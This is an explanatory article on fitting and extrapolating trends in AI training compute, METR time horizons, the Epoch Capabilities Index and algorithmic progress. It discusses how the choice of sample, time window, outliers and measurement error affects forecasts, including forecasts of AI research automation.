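# Fitting and extrapolating trends in AI capability, compute and algorithmic progress

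## The data series and what it means to extend a line through them

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it into the future. In artificial intelligence, the quantities are mostly the computation that goes into AI models and how well those models perform. The longest data series covers only about fifteen years, and some of the most quoted cover two or three. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, discusses the method alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power. Forecasters use it to estimate the size of next year's training runs, and also to predict when AI systems could carry out AI research themselves.

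### The four series

**Training compute** is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that a developer uses to train a model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers to fit large amounts of data. Each data point is one model, with its publication date and an estimate of its training compute. The main compiler is Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It lists a Johns Hopkins University language model published in September 2010 at 5.4×10^16 FLOP and estimates about 5×10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, roughly ten billion times as much. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* covered more than 3,000 models in September 2025, but the trend that forecasters quote is based on far fewer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses only the 42 language models from 2020 onwards that ranked among the top five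 by compute when they came out. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives a growth rate of 5x a year since 2020.

**Time horizon** is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compiles the series. Each point is one model, and METR derives its horizon from the model's successes and failures on software tasks with known human completion times. The horizon describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how many hours it can run unattended, a misreading that METR addresses in the FAQ of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for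 Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

The time-horizon data set is small, with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). The growth rate of the time horizon depends on the years included. A METR researcher who helped write the original paper puts the long-run trend at one doubling every six to seven months, while the more recent figure in circulation is four months, which also appears in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That article covers *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), the 20 November 2026 update in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

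The **Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)** gives each model a single capability score, which Epoch AI estimates by combining results from many benchmarks (standard tests). It used nearly 40 benchmarks when it introduced the index. Each data point is a model's release date and score, and the scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2026 Epoch AI had scores for more than 200 models, but it fitted its current trend only to the 13 reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) that had the highest score on the day of their release. That line rises by 14 points a year, while a separate line through ten earlier non-reasoning models rises by 6.

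**Algorithmic progress** is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If reaching some test score takes at least 10^25 FLOP one year and 2.5×10^24 the next, algorithmic progress over that year was fourfold. Researchers infer the rate by comparing models whose compute and performance they know, so the number of data points and the estimated rate both depend on which models they select and which level of performance they fix. The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's dashboard has rates for training compute, chips and the ECI, but none for algorithmic progress.

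### Logarithmic scales and doubling times

A quantity that grows fivefold every year goes from 1 to 5, 25, 125, 625 and 3,125 in five years. On an ordinary chart ten centimetres high, the first four of these six values would all lie within the bottom four millimetres and be hard to tell apart. A logarithmic axis gives equal distances to equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 5 takes up as much height as the step from 625 to 3,125. In base-10 logarithms the values are about 0, 0.7, 1.4, 2.1, 2.8 and 3.5, which lie on a straight line. A straight line on such a chart therefore means constant percentage growth, and its slope is the growth rate. Forecasters often express that slope in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, per year. Fivefold growth is about 0.7 OOM a year.

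The same rate can appear as a doubling time, the time a quantity growing at a constant percentage rate takes to double. If *g* is the growth factor per year, the doubling time in months is

12 × ln 2 / ln *g*

and, in the other direction, a doubling time of *T* months corresponds to a growth factor of 2^(12/*T*) per year. For training compute this gives 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or about 5.2 months.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | OOM per year |
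|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5x | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| AI computing power sold per quarter | 2.5x | 9 months | 0.40 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49x | 1.7 years | 0.17 |
| Time horizon, at one doubling every 7 months | 3.3x | 7 months | 0.52 |
| Time horizon, at one doubling every 4 months | 8x | 4 months | 0.90 |

Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in growth. Over two years, the horizon grows by a factor of about 11 if it doubles every seven months and 64 if it doubles every four.

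Equal distances on a logarithmic axis may not be equally hard to cover. Fithian estimated how the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI systems changes with the time the tasks take people. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

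The ECI is plotted on a linear axis, so a straight line means a constant number of points per year. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so percentage growth (such as "9%" for a rise from 150 to 164) and doubling times are meaningless.

### Fitting a line, and two kinds of interval

The standard way to draw the line is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. A data point's residual is its observed value minus the line's value at that date. Five of the 13 models behind Epoch AI's ECI trend serve as examples of residuals.

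| Model | Release | ECI score | Value on the line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |

The residuals for all 13 releases sum to zero, as they must under least squares, and a typical one is a little over one point. Squaring gives large misses disproportionate weight, and GPT-5 Pro alone accounts for nearly a third of the sum of squares. With so few releases, a single unusual one can tilt the line.

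Such a fit gives two ranges of uncertainty, which readers often confuse. The *slope interval* is the range of growth rates compatible with the data, given the assumed shape of the trend. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 5x a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x, which corresponds to doubling times of 6.0 to 4.6 months. The *prediction interval* is the range in which a future observation should fall. It includes both the uncertainty about the line and the next model's deviation from it, so it is always wider than the uncertainty about the line alone.

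Epoch AI calculates both a slope interval and a prediction interval by refitting the ECI trend to 500 resampled versions of the scores. The slope interval is the middle 90% of the resulting slopes, and the prediction interval also includes the scatter of models around each refitted line. For 1 January 2027, the central line is at about 170, with a 90% prediction interval from 166.2 to 176.4. Scatter alone would give a range of about two points either way, so much of the ten-point width comes from uncertainty about the scores and the line.

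The ECI interval also applies specifically to the next model to set a record. Between June and the end of August 2026, no model in Epoch AI's data beat Claude Fable 5's 162.5, while the trend line rose to about 165. Such a gap is normal because the record stays flat until a new model beats it.

### Three claims from one line

People can use a fitted line to claim that it summarises past data, that it will hold for the next year, or that it will hold until some distant threshold is crossed. The chart is the same for all three, but each claim after the first needs the assumptions of the one before it and additional ones.

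Extending a trend line requires points that measure the same thing throughout and a growth rate steady enough to describe with one number. The individual points can be imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the METR researcher says the true value could be 3.5 hours or 6.5. But the horizons in the series span several orders of magnitude, so an error of a factor of two in one of them barely changes the slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human task times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

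The choice of period can distort a trend summary more than noisy data points can. A single line fitted to ECI scores from 2023 to 2026 would average a period of growth at 6 points a year with one at 14, and match neither. Epoch AI found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in three of the four capability measures it examined. A single straight line best fit the fourth, which is based on a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code, but there was only about a year of earlier data, too little to give much power to detect a change.

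Extending the line by a year also assumes that whatever drove the growth will continue at about the same pace. That assumption is best supported for training compute. In 2024 Epoch AI recommended 4x to 5x a year as the baseline for future growth, before any adjustment for bottlenecks or speed-ups, and its November 2026 estimate was 5x. The agreement is only mild support for the assumption, since the two estimates share much of their data. Sarma and colleagues also count compute trends among the inputs with real predictive signal for near-term decisions, because those trends follow from hardware economics.

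Capability lines may be less dependable over the same span. METR investigated Anthropic's internal research in autumn 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). A forecast that extended the earlier line for those models would have been much too low within twelve months. The finding concerns one company and draws on its unreleased models, while Epoch AI's index of public models was still following its straight line in the September data.

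The threshold claim is the most ambitious. METR's original paper extended its trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and arrived at 2030. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, which is 3.8 doublings short of that threshold. At seven months per doubling, the trend would reach it in spring 2028, and at four months, in May 2027. Lee reports that METR's interval for the model runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the distance could be from 1.3 to 5.1 doublings. All of these dates assume that the doubling time stays constant until the threshold is reached.

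Extrapolations also assume that the measure will still be meaningful at the values they predict. METR marked values above 16 hours as unreliable on the task suite it was using in mid-2026. Its tasks are also self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months involve other people, so the METR researcher thinks there is no right answer to what an AI with a three-year horizon could do in an actual job. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained in 2025 that many readers had taken METR's chart as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers was five years away, when the study contained little about such systems. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on its own internal research to argue that the 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's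 chart implied. If he is right, a correct forecast of the benchmark would still give the wrong date for the capability that people care about.

### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI systems that can automate AI research lead to far more capable ones. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* sets out the usual reasoning. If recent trends hold, AI agents may match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade. Some economic models predict that automation would then compress many years of progress into months.

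Such a forecast relies on the threshold claim twice. The starting date comes from extending a capability line until it reaches a level that supposedly suffices for automated research. The speed from then on comes from a measured relation between research effort and progress. Those measurements date from when people did most of the research, and the forecast applies them to conditions that no data point covers. Sarma and colleagues want takeoff analyses to undergo the kind of adversarial testing that climate and macroeconomic models receive, with systematic comparison of predictions against outcomes.

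Extending a straight line to the threshold also assumes that progress keeps its old pace until then. But according to the theory of takeoff, AI assistance speeds up progress, and this effect could begin before the threshold. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, while human researchers were still in control of the work. If that holds more widely, the trend will steepen before it reaches the threshold, and the date predicted by the straight line will be too late.

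## Choosing which AI systems and which years to include

Every fitted growth rate depends on which models and years the forecaster includes. The effect of these choices is clearest for training compute, to which researchers have repeatedly fitted trends since 2018. Their published doubling times range from 3.4 months to more than two years, mostly because they included different models and covered different years.

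### OpenAI's 2018 trend

The best-known fit is OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis that later authors usually cite as "AI and Compute". It covers 2012 to 2017, from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that popularised deep learning, to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned Go by playing against itself. Over that period the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5x a year. The first and last systems alone give nearly the same doubling time, since 300,000-fold growth is 18.2 doublings and the two systems are 61 months apart.

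The fit used only 15 systems. OpenAI picked results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate that compute. It left some results that used less compute out of the trend and listed them separately. One of these was the original 2017 Transformer, which introduced the design behind today's language models and used about one twenty-thousandth as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. The line therefore describes the projects that used the most compute each year, which were not always the most influential.

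OpenAI wrote that past trends could not show how long this one would last, but that it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop in the short term. Its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, told a congressional hearing that OpenAI expected the growth to continue for five more years on existing types of hardware (quoted in Carey 2018, *Interpreting AI compute trends*). According to Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Brockman also used the trend to argue that artificial general intelligence could plausibly be near. Carey, however, calculated that the trend would become too expensive for private companies to sustain within about four and a half years.

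GPT-4 came out in March 2023, within Brockman's five years, and shows how far off the line was. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months, it would have doubled 19.1 times in the 65 months from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4, growing about 570,000-fold. Starting from roughly 3×10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, it would have reached 1.7×10^29. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2×10^25, so the extrapolation is about 8,500 times too high. The actual increase was 67-fold, or one doubling every 10.7 months. Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero is only about half as large, but an extrapolation from it would still be 4,600 times too high.

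OpenAI's compute trend ended at about the time OpenAI published it, and this was visible well before GPT-4. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer models to OpenAI's chart and found less than one doubling of compute between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. Staying on the trend would have required an experiment roughly 100 times larger than GPT-3, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

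### Sample, period and grouping

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected data on 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. They found that training compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022, or every 10.7 months for the largest models alone. In an appendix, they fit separate lines to each period and each group of models to explain why their result differs from OpenAI's. Epoch AI treats the paper as its own first analysis of the trend.

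| Period | All models | Regular-scale models | Large-scale models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2012 to Dec 2017 | 3.7 months (31 models) | 4.5 months (24) | 3.0 months (7, from Sept 2015) |
| Dec 2017 to Feb 2022 | 4.5 months (62) | 4.2 months (47) | 8.7 months (15) |
| Whole period | 5.7 months (93) | 5.7 months (72) | 10.7 months (19, from Sept 2015) |

Sample size explains little of the difference. With twice as many models as OpenAI had, the same years give a doubling time of 3.7 months instead of 3.4. Most of it comes from adding the later years. The doubling time for all models over the whole period is longer than in either half because the fitted level drops between them. The line for the early years ends at about 10^21 FLOP, while the line for the later years starts at about 5×10^19, twenty times lower, because the later sample contains many more models that used modest amounts of compute.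 This drop makes a single line through both halves flatter. A change in the mix of models can look like a slowdown even when compute keeps growing for every kind of model.

The other explanation is how the models were grouped. Sevilla and colleagues think a separate class of very large models appeared in late 2015, when a few companies began spending far more than the earlier trend implied. OpenAI's trend line runs from ordinary models to these very large ones, so its slope includes the one-off jump between the two groups as if it were continuing growth. Either explanation is enough to explain the gap between the doubling times of 3.4 and 5.7 months. Sevilla and colleagues prefer the grouping explanation, partly because it better fits what happened after 2017.

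Their evidence for two groups is weaker than the table makes it look. They first decided by eye which models looked unusually large, then chose a threshold that reproduced that decision. A model counts as large if its compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average of models from around the same time, on a logarithmic scale. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 or 0.54 changes the doubling time of large models only from 10.3 months to 10.7 or 11.6. The exact threshold therefore matters little, but the decision to separate out large models nearly doubles the doubling time. They say they are not confident in the distinction.

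The 10.7-month doubling time for large models matches the pace from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4, partly by luck. AlphaGo Zero lies about 15 times above the fitted line for large models, and GPT-4 lies about 14 times above its extension. Extrapolating from AlphaGo Zero at this pace would have predicted GPT-4's training compute almost exactly, while extending the line itself would have predicted 1.4×10^24 FLOP, which is far too little. Forecasters therefore also have to choose a starting point, and it is risky to start from a very large model.

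### One data set, several growth rates

By May 2024 Epoch AI had compute estimates for 333 notable models released since 2010, up from 98 in the 2022 paper. A model counts as notable if it has a highly cited paper, a record result on a recognised benchmark, historical importance or significant use in a product. The estimated growth rate depended heavily on which of these models were included in the fit.

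| Models | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x (3.7x to 4.6x) | 5.9 months |
| Running top ten by compute | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x) | 5.0 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x (7.4x to 12.2x) | 3.7 months |
| Running top ten language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x (3.1x to 7.3x) | 5.2 months |
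| All notable models | Feb 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x (1.5x to 11.8x) | 5.6 months |

Over five years, 4.1x a year multiplies compute by about 1,200, 5.3x by 4,200 and 9.5x by 77,000.

The language-model figure is the most misleading, though it is also the most tempting for forecasters today because language models are now the systems of most interest. Language models started small in 2017 and caught up with the largest game-playing and vision systems around 2020. Until then, their growth combined the general growth of the frontier with a one-time catch-up. Among the top ten language models, growth then fell to about 5x a year. OpenAI's 2018 line had a similar fault, since it represented a one-time change as a permanent rate.

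A narrower sample can give an even worse estimate. Fitting only the five flagship GPT models gives growth of 10.9x a year, with an interval from 4.0x to 62.6x. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, interpreted the same series as a sign of slowing, because the gaps between the first four releases had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000.

Estimates of frontier compute growth depend on how "frontier" is defined. Epoch AI's 2024 rule counts a model as frontier if it was in the top ten by compute when released, which gives growth of 5.3x a year (90% interval 4.9x to 5.7x). The older rule, with a cut-off of 0.76 standard deviations, gives 3.7x a year (3.4x to 4.0x) from the same database over the same years. The two intervals do not overlap. Each accounts for the scatter among the models that passed its rule, but not for the choice of rule. Changing the size of the top group has little effect,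 since any cut-off from the top five to the top 20 gives growth between 5.15x and 5.44x a year.

Lohn used a third rule and kept only models with at least 10% of the compute of the previous record holder. Under such a rule, one very large model sets the threshold for years afterwards. After AlphaGo Zero, no model below 3×10^22 FLOP would qualify. Trends fitted only to record-setting models are even more sensitive to single models, and Sevilla and colleagues warn against fitting them. When they removed AlphaGo Zero and the slightly earlier AlphaGo Master, the number of record-setters after 2016 rose from seven to nine, because some models that used less compute than those two now counted as records.

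### Testing for a break around 2018

Fitting one line through the top ten from 2010 to 2024 assumes a constant growth rate. Epoch AI compared this simple exponential with three alternatives. A kinked exponential changes slope at some date without a jump in level. A discontinuous exponential can change both slope and level. A hyperbolic curve has a growth rate that keeps rising until the curve becomes infinite at a finite date.

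A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data at least as well, so the comparison needs a penalty for flexibility. The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) supplies one:

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *L* is the likelihood of the data under the best fit of that type, *n* is the number of data points and *k* is the number of fitted parameters. Lower values are better. With 333 models, each additional parameter raises the BIC by 5.8, and a kink adds two parameters, a date and a second slope. On the scale Lohn gives, a difference below 2 is insignificant and one between 5 and 10 is strong evidence. In his own data, the BIC was 32 lower for a kinked line than for a straight one.

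Epoch AI also used tenfold cross-validation, which fits each curve to nine-tenths of the models, predicts the remaining tenth, and repeats this until every model has been predicted once. The cross-validation error is the mean squared error of those predictions. In the table, the first number in each cell is the BIC relative to the simple exponential, and the second is the cross-validation error.

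| Curve | All notable models | Top ten, with AlphaGo Master and Zero | Top ten, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential | 0; 3.27 | 0; 0.74 | 0; 0.53 |
| Kinked | +6.2; 3.27 | −37.9; 0.63 | −20.9; 0.51 |
| Discontinuous | +9.5; 3.28 | −44.2; 0.60 | −19.2; 0.54 |
| Hyperbolic | +2.7; 3.24 | +36.7; 1.02 | +39.1; 0.76 |

For notable models as a whole, no other curve clearly fits better than the simple exponential. For the top ten, the BIC strongly favours a break around 2018 and rejects the hyperbolic curve. But nearly half of the kinked line's advantage comes from two systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Without them, its lead shrinks from 37.9 to 20.9, the kinked and discontinuous curves swap ranks, and the cross-validation errors of all three exponential versions become almost equal.

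The two AlphaGo systems also change the estimate of recent growth. The kinked fit gives 3.3x a year after 2018 with them and 4.2x without them. Both date from 2017, just before the break, and lie far above other systems of that time, so they raise the end of the earlier segment. Because a kinked line has no gap, the later segment must start at that higher point and rise more slowly to meet the models of 2024. A discontinuous fit can start the later segment lower, so it gives 4.4x with the AlphaGo systems and 4.8x without them. The estimate of recent growth therefore ranges from 3.3x to 4.8x a year, depending on whether the AlphaGo systems are included and whether the fit allows a gap. Over five years, total growth at those two rates differs by a factor of 6.5.

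Epoch AI prefers to leave the two systems out, arguing that they are atypical because most of their training compute went into simulating games to generate data. This is a reasonable argument, and it does not depend on how the exclusion affects the slope. But the same argument could have been made in 2018, when AlphaGo Zero was the headline result of OpenAI's chart. Leaving the systems out looks obvious now that the field has moved on to language models, but it was much less obvious when Go was the field's most famous success.

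Both tests are limited as guides to the future. Cross-validation mostly measures how well a curve predicts models that fall between others in the data, which is easier than predicting past the end of the data. The BIC treats each model as independent evidence, but models from one company often share hardware and budgets. A search for breaks can also produce absurd results near the end of a series. When Epoch AI resampled the notable models, the best break date sometimes fell as late as October 2023, which left few models to determine the final slope. As a result, the 90% interval for recent growth in the kinked fit ran from 3.9x a year to more than 100,000x.

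### What a short window can show

Using only recent data avoids relying on an outdated trend but makes the estimate less certain, as the last row of the growth table shows. From February 2022 to May 2024, the training compute of notable models grew by 4.4x a year, with an interval from 1.5x to 11.8x, or doubling times from 20 months down to 3.4 months. Epoch AI concluded that the earlier trend had held, and the central estimate agrees with it. But the interval is wide enough to include OpenAI's discredited rate of 11.5x a year.

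The standard error of a slope shows why. For *n* models spread evenly over *T* years, with a typical scatter σ around the line, it is approximately

σ√12 / (*T*√*n*)

If models are released at a steady rate, halving the window halves both *T* and *n*, so the error grows by a factor of 2.8. On a logarithmic scale, the interval for 2022 to 2024 is 9.5 times as wide as the one for 2010 to 2024. The shorter window explains a factor of 6.4, and having fewer models can explain most of the rest.

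A long series with many models is much less sensitive to its starting date. Sevilla and colleagues could not say whether the deep learning era began in 2010 or 2012, but the two dates gave similar doubling times of 5.6 and 5.7 months.

### Models with undisclosed compute

The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's dashboard reports a total increase of about 10,000-fold among the top five language models since 2020. At 5x a year, growth from the start of 2020 would reach that total in 5.7 years, in autumn 2025, about a year before that edition. The last year of the trend seems to have little data behind it.

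In July 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4, then a year old, as the largest known training run. Had the trend continued, the largest run would by then have used five times as much compute. Perhaps nobody had trained a larger model, but it seems more likely that developers had done so without publishing enough for anyone to estimate the compute. Sevilla and colleagues had already listed unpublished large models among the possible causes of the slowdown they saw after 2016, and Lohn wrote in 2023 that AI companies treat the size of their largest models as proprietary.

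Such gaps bias the slope because they are concentrated among the largest models. If closed models drop out, smaller models with published details move into the top five and the trend line flattens. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the record grew by 4.3x a year. If a forecaster assumed that Grok 4 still held the record in July 2026, the estimate would fall to 3.4x a year only because information was missing. Omitting the missing year avoids that error but hides any recent change in growth.

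Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page counts more than 3,700 models in the database in November 2026, but adding more models does not help if the largest training runs are missing. The page also estimates that compute spending is growing by 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. These estimates are useful because both companies keep their training runs secret. But spending also pays for experiments and for serving customers, so a company can double it without doubling the size of its largest training run.

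### The start year of the time-horizon trend

The time-horizon series is shorter and has fewer models than the compute series, so the start year matters more. In January 2026, METR published new horizon estimates based on a larger set of tasks, along with doubling times for three start years.

| Data since | Old tasks, days (95% interval) | New tasks, days (95% interval) | Growth per year, new tasks | Growth over two years |
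|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 | 3.6x | 13x |
| 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) | 7x | 48x |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17x | 300x |

All three rows end with the same models. Starting the data in 2024 instead of 2019 changes the forecast for two years ahead by a factor of 23.

The doubling times shorten steadily down the columns, as they would if progress were accelerating, but the evidence for acceleration depends on the tasks. The doubling time since 2023 lies within the interval for the full series on the old tasks but outside it on the new ones. METR attributes the change to lower estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 (down 35% and 57%) and higher ones for GPT-5 (up 55%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (up 11%), both of which steepen the trend line.

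Both task sets give 196 days, but the two estimates are not fully independent. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so the "new" trend since 2019 uses the old estimates for its first three models. METR also re-estimated only 14 of the original 33 models, because some were no longer available and others were so far behind the frontier at release that METR did not expect them to affect the trend.

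Neither 2019 nor 2024, the first and last start years in the table, is a safe default. Starting in 2019 gives great weight to three early models that could complete only very short tasks. If the fit starts in 2024, it uses less than two years of data, and METR's table gives no interval for it. A forecaster who prefers the 89-day figure needs a reason to think that something changed around 2024, such as the arrival of reasoning models, and should state it before checking which start year gives the fastest growth.

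### A procedure for choosing the data

Researchers should write down the inclusion rule before they fit a trend. The rule should state what counts as a frontier model, what happens to models without published figures, and which kinds of system are out of scope. Sevilla and colleagues fitted trends before settling their rule, and although their thresholds proved robust, a reader cannot tell how many other groupings the data would have supported. Varying only the number in a rule, such as top five or top 20, is a weak check and reveals far less than replacing the rule with a different one, as Epoch AI did when it moved from standard deviations to a running top ten.

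The forecaster should fit trends over several windows, including a long one, a recent one, and one that starts at an event that plausibly affected growth, and report all the results. If the fitted trends are similar, the choice of start year has little effect on the forecast. If they differ, as METR's do, the forecast should include the range between them, because the uncertainty interval for the slope in any one window doesn't reflect that variation.

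The last step is to remove models one at a time and refit. Removing model *i* lowers the slope by

(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*) *e*ᵢ / [*S* (1 − *h*ᵢ)]

where *t*ᵢ is the model's release date, *t̄* the average date, *e*ᵢ the model's residual and *S* the sum of squared distances of all dates from the average. The term *h*ᵢ, called leverage, equals 1/*n* + (*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)²/*S*. A model therefore has most influence when it is both far from the middle of the period and far from the line.

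A small example uses seven models from METR's January table: two versions of GPT-4, from March and November 2023, and five models from 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5). A line through their horizons on the new tasks has a doubling time of 138 days, close to METR's 131 for its fuller set. Removing any one of the 2025 models changes the doubling time by less than three days. Removing the March version of GPT-4 shortens it to 113 days, and removing the November version lengthens it to 152. The forecast is most sensitive to the two GPT-4 versions, which have horizons of under four minutes and whose estimates METR had just cut by 35% and 57%.

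An influential model may still be valid data, so removing it needs a reason other than its effect on the slope. Publishing the result with and without it, as Epoch AI did for the AlphaGo systems, lets readers judge for themselves. Closely related models should also be removed together. If only AlphaGo Zero is removed, AlphaGo Master remains at nearly the same date and far above the line, so the fit may hardly change.

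## Measurement error in each data point

METR estimates a model's time horizon by giving the model a range of tasks, recording which ones it completes, and fitting a curve to the results. Each point on a time-horizon chart therefore depends on the assumptions behind that estimate. Errors that vary at random from model to model make the slope of the trend less certain, and errors that grow from older models to newer ones bias it.

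### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 task suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. Most are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and the longest take between 20 and 30 hours.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to complete the task as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the arithmetic mean is two and a half. According to METR, using arithmetic means would make its human times about 25% longer. METR also leaves out failed attempts, although a person giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes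 longer than that.

Drew Nguyen and William Fithian report that 29% of the tasks have no usable human times, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead. Measured times are rarest among the longest tasks, which matter most for current models. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured times.

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR based its results on a very small and biased sample of its peers. This objection is stronger against the level of the horizons than against their growth. If METR's testers were all 30% slower than typical engineers, every task length and every horizon would be too long by the same factor, and the doubling time would stay the same. The growth rate is wrong only if the testers' bias varies with task length.

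In the next step, the model attempts each task about six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^β]

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes people a time *t*. The fit chooses *h* and β separately for each model, and β determines how steeply success falls with task length. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

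*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the second factor is 1, so the 50% horizon is simply *h*. The 80% horizon is *h* / 4^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, *h* is 11 hours 59 minutes and β is about 0.6, which puts the 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon. The same curve gives a success rate of 98% on one-minute tasks, 66% on four-hour tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks. Since no task is longer than 30 hours, METR has no results from the range where this model would nearly always fail, and little data to constrain the curve for the longest tasks.

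METR gives less weight to tasks from large families, because similar tasks provide overlapping evidence. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. Evidence from repeated attempts at the same task overlaps even more. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one model at one task would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR would therefore need more tasks to make its estimates much more precise, because running a model more often on the same tasks adds little precision.

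METR calculates an uncertainty interval with a bootstrap, which repeats the fit on many resampled versions of the data. Each round draws task families at random, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then draws tasks within those families and attempts at those tasks. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons, which is 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. It reflects how much the estimate depends on which tasks happen to be in the suite. It doesn't account for errors in the human times or the choice of curve, because every round uses the same human times and the same type of curve.

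### How much the analysis choices matter

In March 2026, METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a note on how much its estimates depend on such choices. It was prompted by a mistake in METR's fit, which until 3 March included a penalty on steep curves, a form of regularisation, that made every curve slightly too shallow. This lengthened the estimated horizons of strong models. They succeed at most of the tasks, so their curves cross 50% near the long end of the suite, and a shallower curve crosses even later. It shortened the horizons of weak models, whose curves cross near the short end, because a shallower curve crosses earlier there. Correcting the mistake reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

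The logistic curve can cause a similar problem even without any mistake. Under the curve, success on very short tasks is almost certain, but models sometimes fail at them. In this kind of fit, a failure at a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds ten times as much to the loss as a failure at one with a predicted rate of 50%. A shallower curve reduces this loss, but for a strong model it also lengthens the 50% horizon. METR demonstrated this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled.

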